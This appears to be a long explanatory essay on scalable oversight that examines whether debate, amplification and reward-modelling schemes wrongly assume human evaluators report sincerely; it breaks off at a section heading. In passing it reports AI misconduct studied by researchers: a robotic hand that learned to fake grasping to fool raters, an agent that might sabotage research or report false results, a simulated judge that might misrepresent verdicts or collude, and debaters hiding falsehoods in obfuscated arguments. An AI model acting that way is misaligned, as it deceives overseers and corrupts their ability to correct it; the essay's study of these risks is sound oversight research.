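# Scalable oversight and the assumption that human evaluators want to give accurate signals

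## What is scalable oversight, and what does it ask of human evaluators?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check on their own. Proposed solutions usually have other AI systems help human evaluators, the people whose judgement of a system's output is used to train or check that system. Evaluators who label outputs for pay are called raters, and those who decide debates between AI systems are called judges.

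*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills ...". An older definition, from 2016, concerned how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. The two problems overlap, since an expert with a free week can check things that a busy one cannot. But extra time alone may not be enough when the evaluator is less able than the system.

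### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Scalable oversight extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people judge to be good in cases where nobody can write a formula for "good". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the primary way of adapting large language models before release, and traces its standard form to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

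The procedure begins with a person comparing two of the model's outputs and picking the better one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. They could also call two clips equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. With a chatbot, the rater typically compares two replies to the same prompt.

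Next, the developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer and gives each output a score. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Raters judge the new outputs, and the cycle repeats. This method is attractive because it needs little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model supplied the rest. As a result, each human choice affects the scores of many outputs that no human sees.

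The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, sets it out as follows. Every output has a hidden strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person picks A is

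P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A is ahead by one point, and about 88% when A is ahead by two. To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick A over B four times out of five, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or roughly 1.4 points in A's favour, whatever their reasons for picking A.

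Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. This assumption accounts for occasional random mistakes, but not for raters who consistently favour the wrong output.

Raters may reward flawed output whenever they can't see the flaw. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers used RLHF to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw a flat image of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. In another study they cite, people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns more generally that once a system's abilities exceed the evaluator's, unreliable feedback can reward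 output that only looks good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that even an expert would find it very hard to directly judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

Three proposals from 2018 still shape the field. Each keeps a human in the loop and changes what the human has to do.

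*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems, each trained to win, answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of dispute down to a point small enough to check, rather than survey every consideration. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a claim to be tested. Formal work has tended to treat the judge as part of the setting. For example,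 *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends modelling the judge as a parameter of the game, not as a player.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a human expert uses copies of an AI system to help answer a question too large to answer alone, such as what the main risks are in a hundred-page design. The expert breaks the question into subquestions, passes these to the copies and combines their replies. Developers then train the AI to reproduce the combined answer, and the expert repeats the process with copies of the improved AI. The only standard for a good answer comes from how the human splits questions and combines replies. In the 2018 experiments, on five algorithmic puzzles, a hand-written program took the human's place, so the results leave open whether people can do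 this.

Recursive reward modelling applies RLHF in layers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the user train a simple assistant with ordinary feedback, then use it to evaluate a more capable system. To judge an AI-written novel, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters. The person still judges both the novel and the assistants' help. The approach depends on evaluation being easier than production, an assumption that Leike and colleagues state and expect to hold for many tasks. With each added layer, the user does a smaller share of the checking and has to trust the assistants for more of it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors in one layer grow in the next.

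Each scheme uses AI to "amplify the signal supplied by human judgment", as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) puts it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory running such a protocol in production. Evidence about how real evaluators behave therefore has to come from RLHF, experiments and other kinds of paid judgement.

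### Competence, effort and intent

An amplified signal is only useful if the original signal was accurate, meaning that the feedback correctly measures what the training procedure uses it to measure. Accurate feedback requires an evaluator to have the competence to judge, make the effort to do so, and intend to report the judgement honestly.

Suppose a developer's training goal (what it wants the model to learn to do) is to write reliable software. A rater compares two versions of a program that handles refunds for an online shop, each several thousand lines long. Version A is tidy and well commented, but it refunds customers twice if they press the refund button twice in quick succession. Version B is plainer and doesn't have this bug, but the rater picks A.

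She may have read every line but lacked the competence to spot the problem because she didn't know enough about simultaneous requests. Or she may know all about them but have made too little effort, skimming the code and pressing the button only once. She may also have seen the bug and said nothing. People have many reasons for that, most of them ordinary. She might have to write an explanation unpaid, or have gathered that the developer likes tidy code. She might also want the model to fail. In every case, the same entry goes into the database, and the reward model raises A's score by the same amount.

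The remedies have little in common. Debate is a good remedy for missing knowledge. A second AI system points to the line in question and describes the double click, so a rater who could never have found the bug can confirm it. Debate may also help the rater who skims, because one line is quicker to check than several thousand, but only if she reads the exchange with some care. The rater who had already seen the bug learns nothing from the debate and still has her reason for keeping quiet.

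Scalable oversight addresses the limits of evaluators' competence. In its standard experimental design, called sandwiching, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result afterwards. Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts as "well aligned" but short of some crucial skill or knowledge. Researchers using this design therefore study the effects of missing expertise in evaluators whose good will is assumed.

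Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which call for a different method. They class careless mistakes and malicious raters as tractable, and people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. That seems right for ordinary labelling, where a developer can catch a careless rater by checking some of her work. But checking requires someone who can judge the work, and on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for, the developer may be unable to tell a lazy verdict from a diligent one. The "tractable" problems then become hard for the same reason as the fundamental one.

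Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose effort and beliefs it cannot observe. For example, a car owner does not see whether the mechanic inspected the brakes, and cannot tell whether he really thinks they need replacing. Here the principal is the developer, who commissions the feedback and sets its rules and payments, and the agent is the evaluator. ("Evaluator" is the safer word, because "agent" nearly always means the AI system in writing about AI.) Payment can make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per example, which gives raters an incentive to cut corners.

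The car owner at least finds out when the brakes fail. A developer can test a rater by slipping in tasks whose answers it already knows, but these only show how the rater behaves on problems that somebody has already solved.

This relationship is easy to miss in the founding papers because some of them describe settings where it doesn't arise. Leike and colleagues consider one AI system serving one user, who gives feedback about their own intentions. The principal and the evaluator are then the same person, who has little to gain from self-deception. They also compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers at each level, up to the chief executive, assess their staff and adjust salaries. They write that such a company can solve problems that no individual could even evaluate, if "every employee of this company is very competent at their job". Real companies also need their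 staff to act in the company's interest, and they spend a good deal on bonuses, audits and supervision to encourage this.

### What should an evaluator be truthful about?

Saying that an evaluator reports honestly assumes that there is a particular answer she should report. The refund bug has such an answer, because the shop either pays twice or it does not. It is less clear that there is one when raters judge whether a reply is harmful, offensive or helpful. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that AI developers have used raters in three different roles, mostly without defending the choice or even noticing it.

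In the first model, extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, so a rater who disagrees with a designer is wrong in this model. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened prospective raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them.

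Evidence is different, because the rater may know something that the designers do not. This may be a fact, such as whether a medicine is toxic at a given dose, or what some community finds offensive. Coyne puts in this category a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter workers for agreement. Designers can still reject evidence, but they have to weigh it first.

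Under the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are. They act as a "mini-legislature" whose decision binds the developer even where no correct answer exists. Coyne thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound, so a lone contractor does not have it.

Whether a rating counts as a lie depends on the choice of model. Suppose a chatbot explains how to open a common type of lock without the key, and the developer's policy treats all such instructions as harmful. The rater, a locksmith, is sure the explanation is harmless and would let the chatbot give it, but she knows that most people where she lives would be uneasy about it. She marks the reply "harmful".

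| The rater's role | What her label should report | Is "harmful" an honest label? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | What the designers would say | Yes |
| Giving evidence about facts | Whether she believes the reply does harm | No, she believes it does none |
| Giving evidence about the community | What she believes most people think | Yes |
| Exercising authority | Her own decision about what the chatbot may say | No, she would allow it |

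The locksmith may be unable to tell which row she is in. The InstructGPT instructions told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own view or community standards. Raters will interpret it differently, so the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is still a conjecture, and Coyne asks for empirical work on how instructions affect raters' judgements. If it is right, some of what looks like carelessness or bad faith in the data comes from sincere people who understood the job differently.

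Quality checks can add to the confusion. Many developers test raters against labels that the designers wrote. This works when raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. But if the developer wanted the locksmith's expert opinion, she scores lower whenever that opinion differs from the labels, which gives her a reason to guess what the designers think. If she does, her agreement score rises, but the developer loses the independent knowledge it hired her for.

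Coyne advises dividing the work by type of question and using the model that fits each: evidence for medication doses, extension for the chatbot's tone, and authority for whether it should take sides in political controversies. Most of the problems that motivate scalable oversight, such as bugs in long programs or errors in technical arguments, are factual, so the evidence model fits them and an evaluator who stays silent about a known flaw is misreporting. On contested questions of value, whether the same conduct counts as misreporting can depend on what the evaluator was asked to do. A member of a representative panel who pushes the model towards her own view of what it should say is doing what the developer asked, but a rater hired to report what her community thinks would corrupt the data by doing the same.

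## Where do the schemes assume that evaluators want to give accurate signals?

Researchers usually make this assumption implicitly, by describing the human evaluator as a mathematical function that takes in a question and returns an answer. This description allows for wrong answers, but not for an evaluator who changes answers to serve their own goals.

### The judge in debate

Irving and colleagues model debate between two AIs as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. They hope that both debaters will be honest at this equilibrium if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

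Only the debaters are players in this game. To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a statement and returns "true" or "false" in a reasonable time. They show that debate between perfect players can then settle questions far too large for H to work through alone. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice states a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her total is false, she must be wrong about one of the halves, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and H tests whether that number is prime. The entire count now depends on that answer, so if a person in H's place called the number prime because she wanted Alice to win, the false total would stand.

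Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory models judges as "limited but free of error". They also worry at length that real judges may fail to follow an argument or may accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. They suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, and training people to judge. These problems and remedies all concern how well people reason. They do consider motive when people play the debaters, and recommend assigning one person to lie because people may prefer honesty even when lying would win. But they propose no experiment in which the judge stands to gain from a wrong verdict.

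Later theory replaces the algorithm with an oracle, which answers any question in one step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a debate can verify the whole contract while a human rater judges only a small, fixed number of its sentences, regardless of its length. To allow for human inconsistency, they let the oracle give random, independent answers. But they also take correctness to be "defined by human judgement", so the model has no separate fact for raters to misreport. If raters habitually approve a bad type of clause so that they can finish early, the clause counts as correct in the model.

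*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that depends even more on the human answer. It is designed to counter obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many subclaims so that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it exists. Alice breaks up the claim, and Bob gives a probability for each part. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. The last round compares Bob's probability with a human judgement.

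The possible reward grows in each round by a factor ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors in its parts. With ρ = 4 and six rounds, the reward for the last comparison can be 4,096 times as large as for the first. An honest Alice wins because of this growth. Bob may misstate probabilities for many rounds, but eventually he or the human oracle "must tell the truth", and the reward Alice then collects outweighs everything she has lost. The rewards are meant to make Bob tell the truth, whereas the proof assumes that the human does.

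More recent work reduces the number of human judgements further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. It shows that log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough for a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, which is about 23 bits for a million gates. That makes careful judging more practical, but it also means that more depends on each answer.

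*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. The judge gets instructions but, unlike the debaters, no rewards. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) comes closer to treating the evaluator as a fallible worker. The human performs the checks and may perform them incorrectly, so the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Whoever applies the method has to estimate both rates. A lazy or confused evaluator would raise the second.

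### The 2025 safety case sketch

The most explicit statement of what debate needs from people is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this case, an AI company uses an AI agent for research. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results, so the company trains it through debate to be honest.

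One of Buhl and colleagues' three key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgements, or an AI simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a judge. They need this because nobody can compare the agent's research with a list of right answers. They compare it instead with an ideal computation, M, which would take far too much computation to run. M works out every possible argument and counterargument and calls a judge at each point where a line of argument ends, called a leaf. If each claim splits into ten and the splitting continues for six levels, M calls a judge a million times, whereas a debate follows one path to one leaf.

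The argument then requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers be mostly true. The judges' motives matter for the second requirement. If the judges all favour a certain conclusion, M combines that preference a million times over, and a debate that imitates M perfectly will reach the same conclusion. Better debaters or a better protocol would only make debate imitate M more closely.

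To support the second step, Buhl and colleagues claim that human judgement has bounded systematic error, meaning that people's shared mistakes stay below some limit. They also claim that the simulated judge, an AI system that predicts human verdicts to save human time, copies those verdicts with bounded systematic error.

They attribute human error to biases, emotions and failures of reasoning, and don't consider that human evaluators might have bad intent. Yet their main worry about the simulated judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

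Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judgement with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they could at least check whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid familiar biases. Buhl and colleagues list weaknesses in this evidence: results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, people may have biases that nobody has identified, and nobody knows how much error is too much. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case and conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind. A trial with known answers also gives a judge little reason to misreport, so an evaluator who did well could still behave differently when the verdict affected her.

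Part of the sketch would hold even if evaluators gave wrong answers on purpose. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, then argue that the agent would need many such errors to sabotage a project. If the error rate is low enough, it makes no difference whether fatigue or malice caused the errors. But for settings where a single error could be disastrous, they suggest that human errors may be rarer when the consequences are more severe. That is plausible for people who try harder when more is at stake, but a person with an interest in the outcome would be most tempted to misreport in those cases.

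### Random and systematic error

Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because these "should wash out over the course of training". Suppose 101 raters each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time, because only about 30 raters are likely to be wrong, and at least 51 would have to be wrong for the majority to be.

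Now suppose that all 101 raters use the same shortcut, such as choosing the more confident answer, and that the shortcut works on 70% of questions. They all give the same answer, so the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single rater, and adding more raters who use the same shortcut would not improve that.

A minority can be enough to spoil the vote. Take a question on which some of the 101 raters share a wrong answer, while the rest judge independently and are right 70% of the time:

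| Raters who share the wrong answer | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | about 93% |
| 30 | about 42% |
| 40 | about 1% |

If 40 of 101 raters are committed to the wrong answer, 51 of the other 61 must be right for the majority to be correct, but on average fewer than 43 are.

Training a reward model combines raters' preferences much as a vote does. If careful raters prefer output A to output B four times out of five, the model scores A about 1.4 points of reward higher. If raters click at random on 30% of comparisons, A's share falls from 80% to 71% and its lead to about 0.9 points. A still ranks above B, and more data will make the estimate more precise. But if many raters reward tidy code whether or not it works, more data will make the reward model score tidy code higher more reliably, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of it.

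Whether an error averages out depends on whether evaluators share it. The majority vote that Irving and colleagues suggest works well against individual quirks, such as one rater's grudge against the developer. Random clicking by low-effort raters also averages out, but hurried raters who all rely on the same cue will bias the result. Employees whose pay depends on the same product launch may lean the same way without ever discussing it, and a majority vote offers no protection against that common interest.

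### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate tolerate shared errors. He models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. The fraction depends on a distribution, μ, which specifies how often each question comes up.

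Irving's protocol lets Bob, the debater who attacks Alice's claim, choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob may overwrite the human's answer with anything he likes.

Suppose that Alice's claim is false and she tries to win by steering the debate to a question that people get wrong. If all the human errors fall within the ε-fraction of answers that Bob is allowed to change, he can correct them, and Alice loses. If her claim is true, Bob will use the same allowance to introduce errors that undermine her case. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up despite errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

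Suppose ε is 1% and μ contains 10,000 equally common questions, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. Alice claims that most of 300 trials of a drug were favourable, and a human judges each trial separately. If all 300 were favourable, Bob can reverse 100 of the judgements and Alice still has 200, which is a majority. If her claim instead rests on a single laboratory result, Bob can win by overwriting the judgement of that result.

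The list of questions that Bob rejects would be too long to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking him about each question as it arises. The developer resets Cliff after every question so that he cannot adapt his answers to the debate, and samples questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. Irving admits that Cliff might have to think through a lot in advance.

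He also points out that μ is hard to choose. It could describe the questions that people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters bring to them, and these may be very different. If people get 10,000 out of a million ordinary questions wrong, their error rate is 1%. But debaters who have learned where the mistakes lie could steer every debate to those 10,000 questions, and the human would then be wrong every time. If Bob's allowance covers 1% of ordinary questions, he can overwrite all of these answers, but then Alice can't win a true claim whose evidence lies among them. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

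In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known answer to compare with. Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

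In reply, Irving suggests two ways to choose ε. Where greater resources produce more accurate answers, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, developers can compare those answers with ordinary ones to get "some purchase" on ε. They would also need to know μ, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving says this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be too small to allow for the errors people make.

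### Does an error bound cover bad intent?

In one respect, Irving's protocol handles bad intent well. Bob may overwrite any answers he chooses, so the guarantee covers the worst possible placement of errors, including the one a saboteur would pick. It holds regardless of why H is wrong, as long as the errors fit within ε and H stays the same.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at an AI company judges debates about safety research, and her bonus depends on releasing a product by the end of the quarter. She answers 999 of every 1,000 ordinary questions as well as she can. The remaining one concerns a result that might delay the release, and she always gives the reassuring answer to it. Her error rate on ordinary questions is 0.1%, far below an ε of 1%.

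A debate about whether the product is safe will go straight to the questions the reviewer misreports. Bob can overwrite her answers, so she cannot get a false claim of safety accepted. But he can also overwrite them when the product is safe, and if all of Alice's evidence depends on those answers, Alice loses then too. This is Dai's analogy with a person in place of the oracle. The protocol protects the developer from the reviewer by giving no useful verdict on the subject the reviewer cares about, which the developer probably cares about too. If the developer measures ε on the questions that arise in this debate, the reviewer's error rate may be close to 100%, which would make the assumption false.

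A motivated evaluator may also change her answers when the rules change. Irving's H depends only on the question, but her answers may also depend on who will read them, what they will be used for and how likely anyone is to check. An estimate of ε from a trial therefore may not hold outside trials. The larger and better-resourced teams that Irving suggests would expose mistakes due to haste or inexperience, but a team from the same company may have the same bonus scheme. Evaluators who knew that Bob's allowance was limited could also exceed it by misreporting on neighbouring questions.

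Once this happens, the evaluator is a third player with her own aims. An equilibrium between the two debaters no longer determines the result, because her best choice depends on what they do, and their best choices depend on what she rewards.

Another commenter on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley, argued that researchers need a much richer theory of human error. He noted that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to bias their errors in a predictable direction. His list is more realistic than a single number, but it still describes things that happen to an evaluator who would otherwise have answered correctly.

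### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts for copies of an AI to answer, and find that the two make similar demands on people. Debate requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, while ordinary amplification requires lying to be harder than questioning a lie when a human asks the questions and judges the replies.

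In amplification, the human can also mislead by choosing which subquestions to ask. Suppose an expert uses it to find the main risks in a hundred-page design. To protect a colleague who wrote the chapter on the cooling system, she can leave that chapter out of her subquestions. Even if every reply is true and she combines them faithfully, the final answer omits a serious risk. The AI system then learns from her example which questions to ask. In debate, an opponent could win by mentioning the cooling system. Irving and colleagues suggest adding a similar check to amplification by training the AI questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers instead of just imitating the human's questions, but the human would still judge what it found.

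Recursive reward modelling, which uses layers of AI assistants to help with evaluation, depends on learning what the user wants. Leike and colleagues assume that developers can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback. They deliberately set aside whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people. That is reasonable when the user gives the feedback. If the developer hires someone else to give it, the method may work as designed but learn that person's intentions instead of the user's. The layers of assistants can make this harder to notice. For example, an evaluator who dislikes reporting security flaws may train an assistant that plays them down, then rely on its summaries when she judges a larger system. Checking her verdict against those summaries won't reveal the problem, because the two will agree.

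### Modelling what evaluators believe

Some researchers have modelled the evaluator's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If the developer knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could treat their reward as a reward for grasping the ball, and so learn something true from a mistaken judgement.

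Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature and forms a belief about how strongly each one is present. Her score for what she observes is

score = sum over all features of (believed strength × value to her)

The correct score would use the actual strengths. If the developer knows her beliefs and has enough varied feedback, it can infer her values from the scores. Lang and Forré work out when this leaves only one possible answer. They also propose ways to do this with an approximate model of her beliefs.

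The rater who compared two refund programs had to choose between A, which was tidy but had a double-refund bug, and B, which was less tidy but correct. Suppose she gives 1 point for tidy code and 3 points for correct refunds. If she misses the bug, she believes A is both tidy and correct, so she gives it 4 points and B 3. A developer who knows she missed the bug can see that her choice of A is consistent with valuing correct refunds highly.

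Now suppose she saw the bug. By her own values, A deserves 1 point and B deserves 3, but she reports a preference for A because objecting would mean unpaid paperwork. The equation has no term for the difference between her conclusion and her report, so a developer using it would have to infer, wrongly, that she missed the bug or that she cares little about correct refunds. To add one, the developer would need to infer both her beliefs and her reasons for misreporting from the same few clicks.

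Attempts to measure incentives also tend to cover only those of the AI system. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores an oversight method by how much better an AI system does when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that one, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means that the AI system does better by being honest. The calculation assumes that the judge's stated probabilities are sincere. A judge who always reported 0.5 to save effort would produce a score of zero, which would be attributed to the method rather than to the judge. This could hardly have happened in the paper's own small experiment, because the judge was a language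 model.

### How good is the case for the assumption?

There is a reasonable case for leaving motive out. A theory that tries to cover everything at once proves very little, and a scheme that fails with sincere judges is unlikely to work with insincere ones. It makes sense to find out first whether a limited but honest judge can supervise a more capable system. Obfuscated arguments show the value of this approach because they are a serious flaw in debate even when the judge is honest, and researchers needed a new protocol to address them. Buhl and colleagues also narrow the problem by choosing AI research as their domain and excluding questions that call for value judgements, on which sincere people would disagree.

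Ordinary management may take care of the rest, since employers already use selection, pay, second opinions and dismissal to get honest work. Debate might make it easier to tell a lazy verdict from a diligent one, because it can reduce a hard question to a few simple facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program that narrows until the two sides disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. A judge can look that up quickly, and so can her supervisor. If a debate requires only a handful of such answers, the developer can put each question to several people and investigate when they disagree.

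This seems to me the best argument for the assumption, and it is persuasive for questions that can be settled by simple facts. It gives the developer a practical way to deal with a careless or dishonest individual. It is much less persuasive when the people checking one another share a reason to ignore problems, because their agreement then proves little.

It also depends on debates reaching such facts. Buhl and colleagues warn that research plans may rest on taste that nobody can defend by step-by-step argument, even in the technical field they chose. If a debate ends with whether an experiment was sensible, a supervisor who disagrees with the judge can't settle the matter by looking up a fact such as a library version. She can only offer a second opinion, and the developer still has to decide which of the two was sincere.

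## Have experiments with human judges tested the assumption?

Researchers have not directly tested the assumption with human judges. Those who study oversight have usually either paid a flat rate to judges they expected to work hard, or paid extra for correct answers. Neither arrangement gives a judge a reason to want the wrong answer to win. So there is a good deal of evidence about how well willing people judge, some about how hard they try, and almost none about whether they report what they believe.

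In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell argued for using social science in AI safety because human biases make it uncertain whether true arguments have an advantage with real judges.

### Sandwiching

The best-known early test, by Bowman and colleagues, used sandwiching, Cotra's 2021 design in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result. Bowman and colleagues define the non-experts as well-meaning, and they also require the experts to make "a good-faith effort" to judge the model's work.

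The experiment had ten participants, hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. The other five answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model that made frequent mistakes, then another 100 alone.

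Surge paid at least $20 an hour and nothing extra for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues report that everyone made a serious effort and sent in several pages of questions and comments. This is mild evidence for the assumption, since it suggests that people can work hard on flat pay. But these were a handful of people in close contact with the researchers, and they saw the right answer after every question. Anyone clicking at random would have seen that they were doing badly and could have guessed that the researchers saw it too.

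On the exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the best version of the model 66%, and people with the model 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. These averages cover eight people, because Bowman and colleagues dropped the strongest performer from each of the two groups for doing too well without help to count as a non-expert.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, analysed the transcripts to find the source of the gain. In 399 attempts at exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the story task. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people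 answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A made-up example shows how much that strategy can raise a score. A person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest, so she gets about 55 right. The model gets 66 right: 30 of the 40 she knows and 36 of the 60 she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 76. These scores are close to the real ones. Yet she has caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions she could not answer herself. If the model improves until it knows everything she knows, she will no longer add anything to its score.

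The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. Hard questions produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would create the same correlation even if the questioning helped. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that people succeeded by cross-examining the model. Deferring is also the easiest option for a bored participant, whose score would look the same as that of someone who deferred after deciding that the model was more likely to be right.

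### Debate with human judges

Early results for debate were poor. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. The debates didn't help even though this line of work tied pay to the quality of answers, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, an extended version of the 2026 paper.

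Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges did better with debates than with consultants. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, because a persuasive adviser arguing for a wrong answer does more harm than a clumsy one. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

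Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, since a judge who copies an adviser that is right half the time does no better than tossing a coin. A real AI system would normally give its own best answer, which would usually be right. Researchers call this setup open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

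### The confirmation-bias experiments

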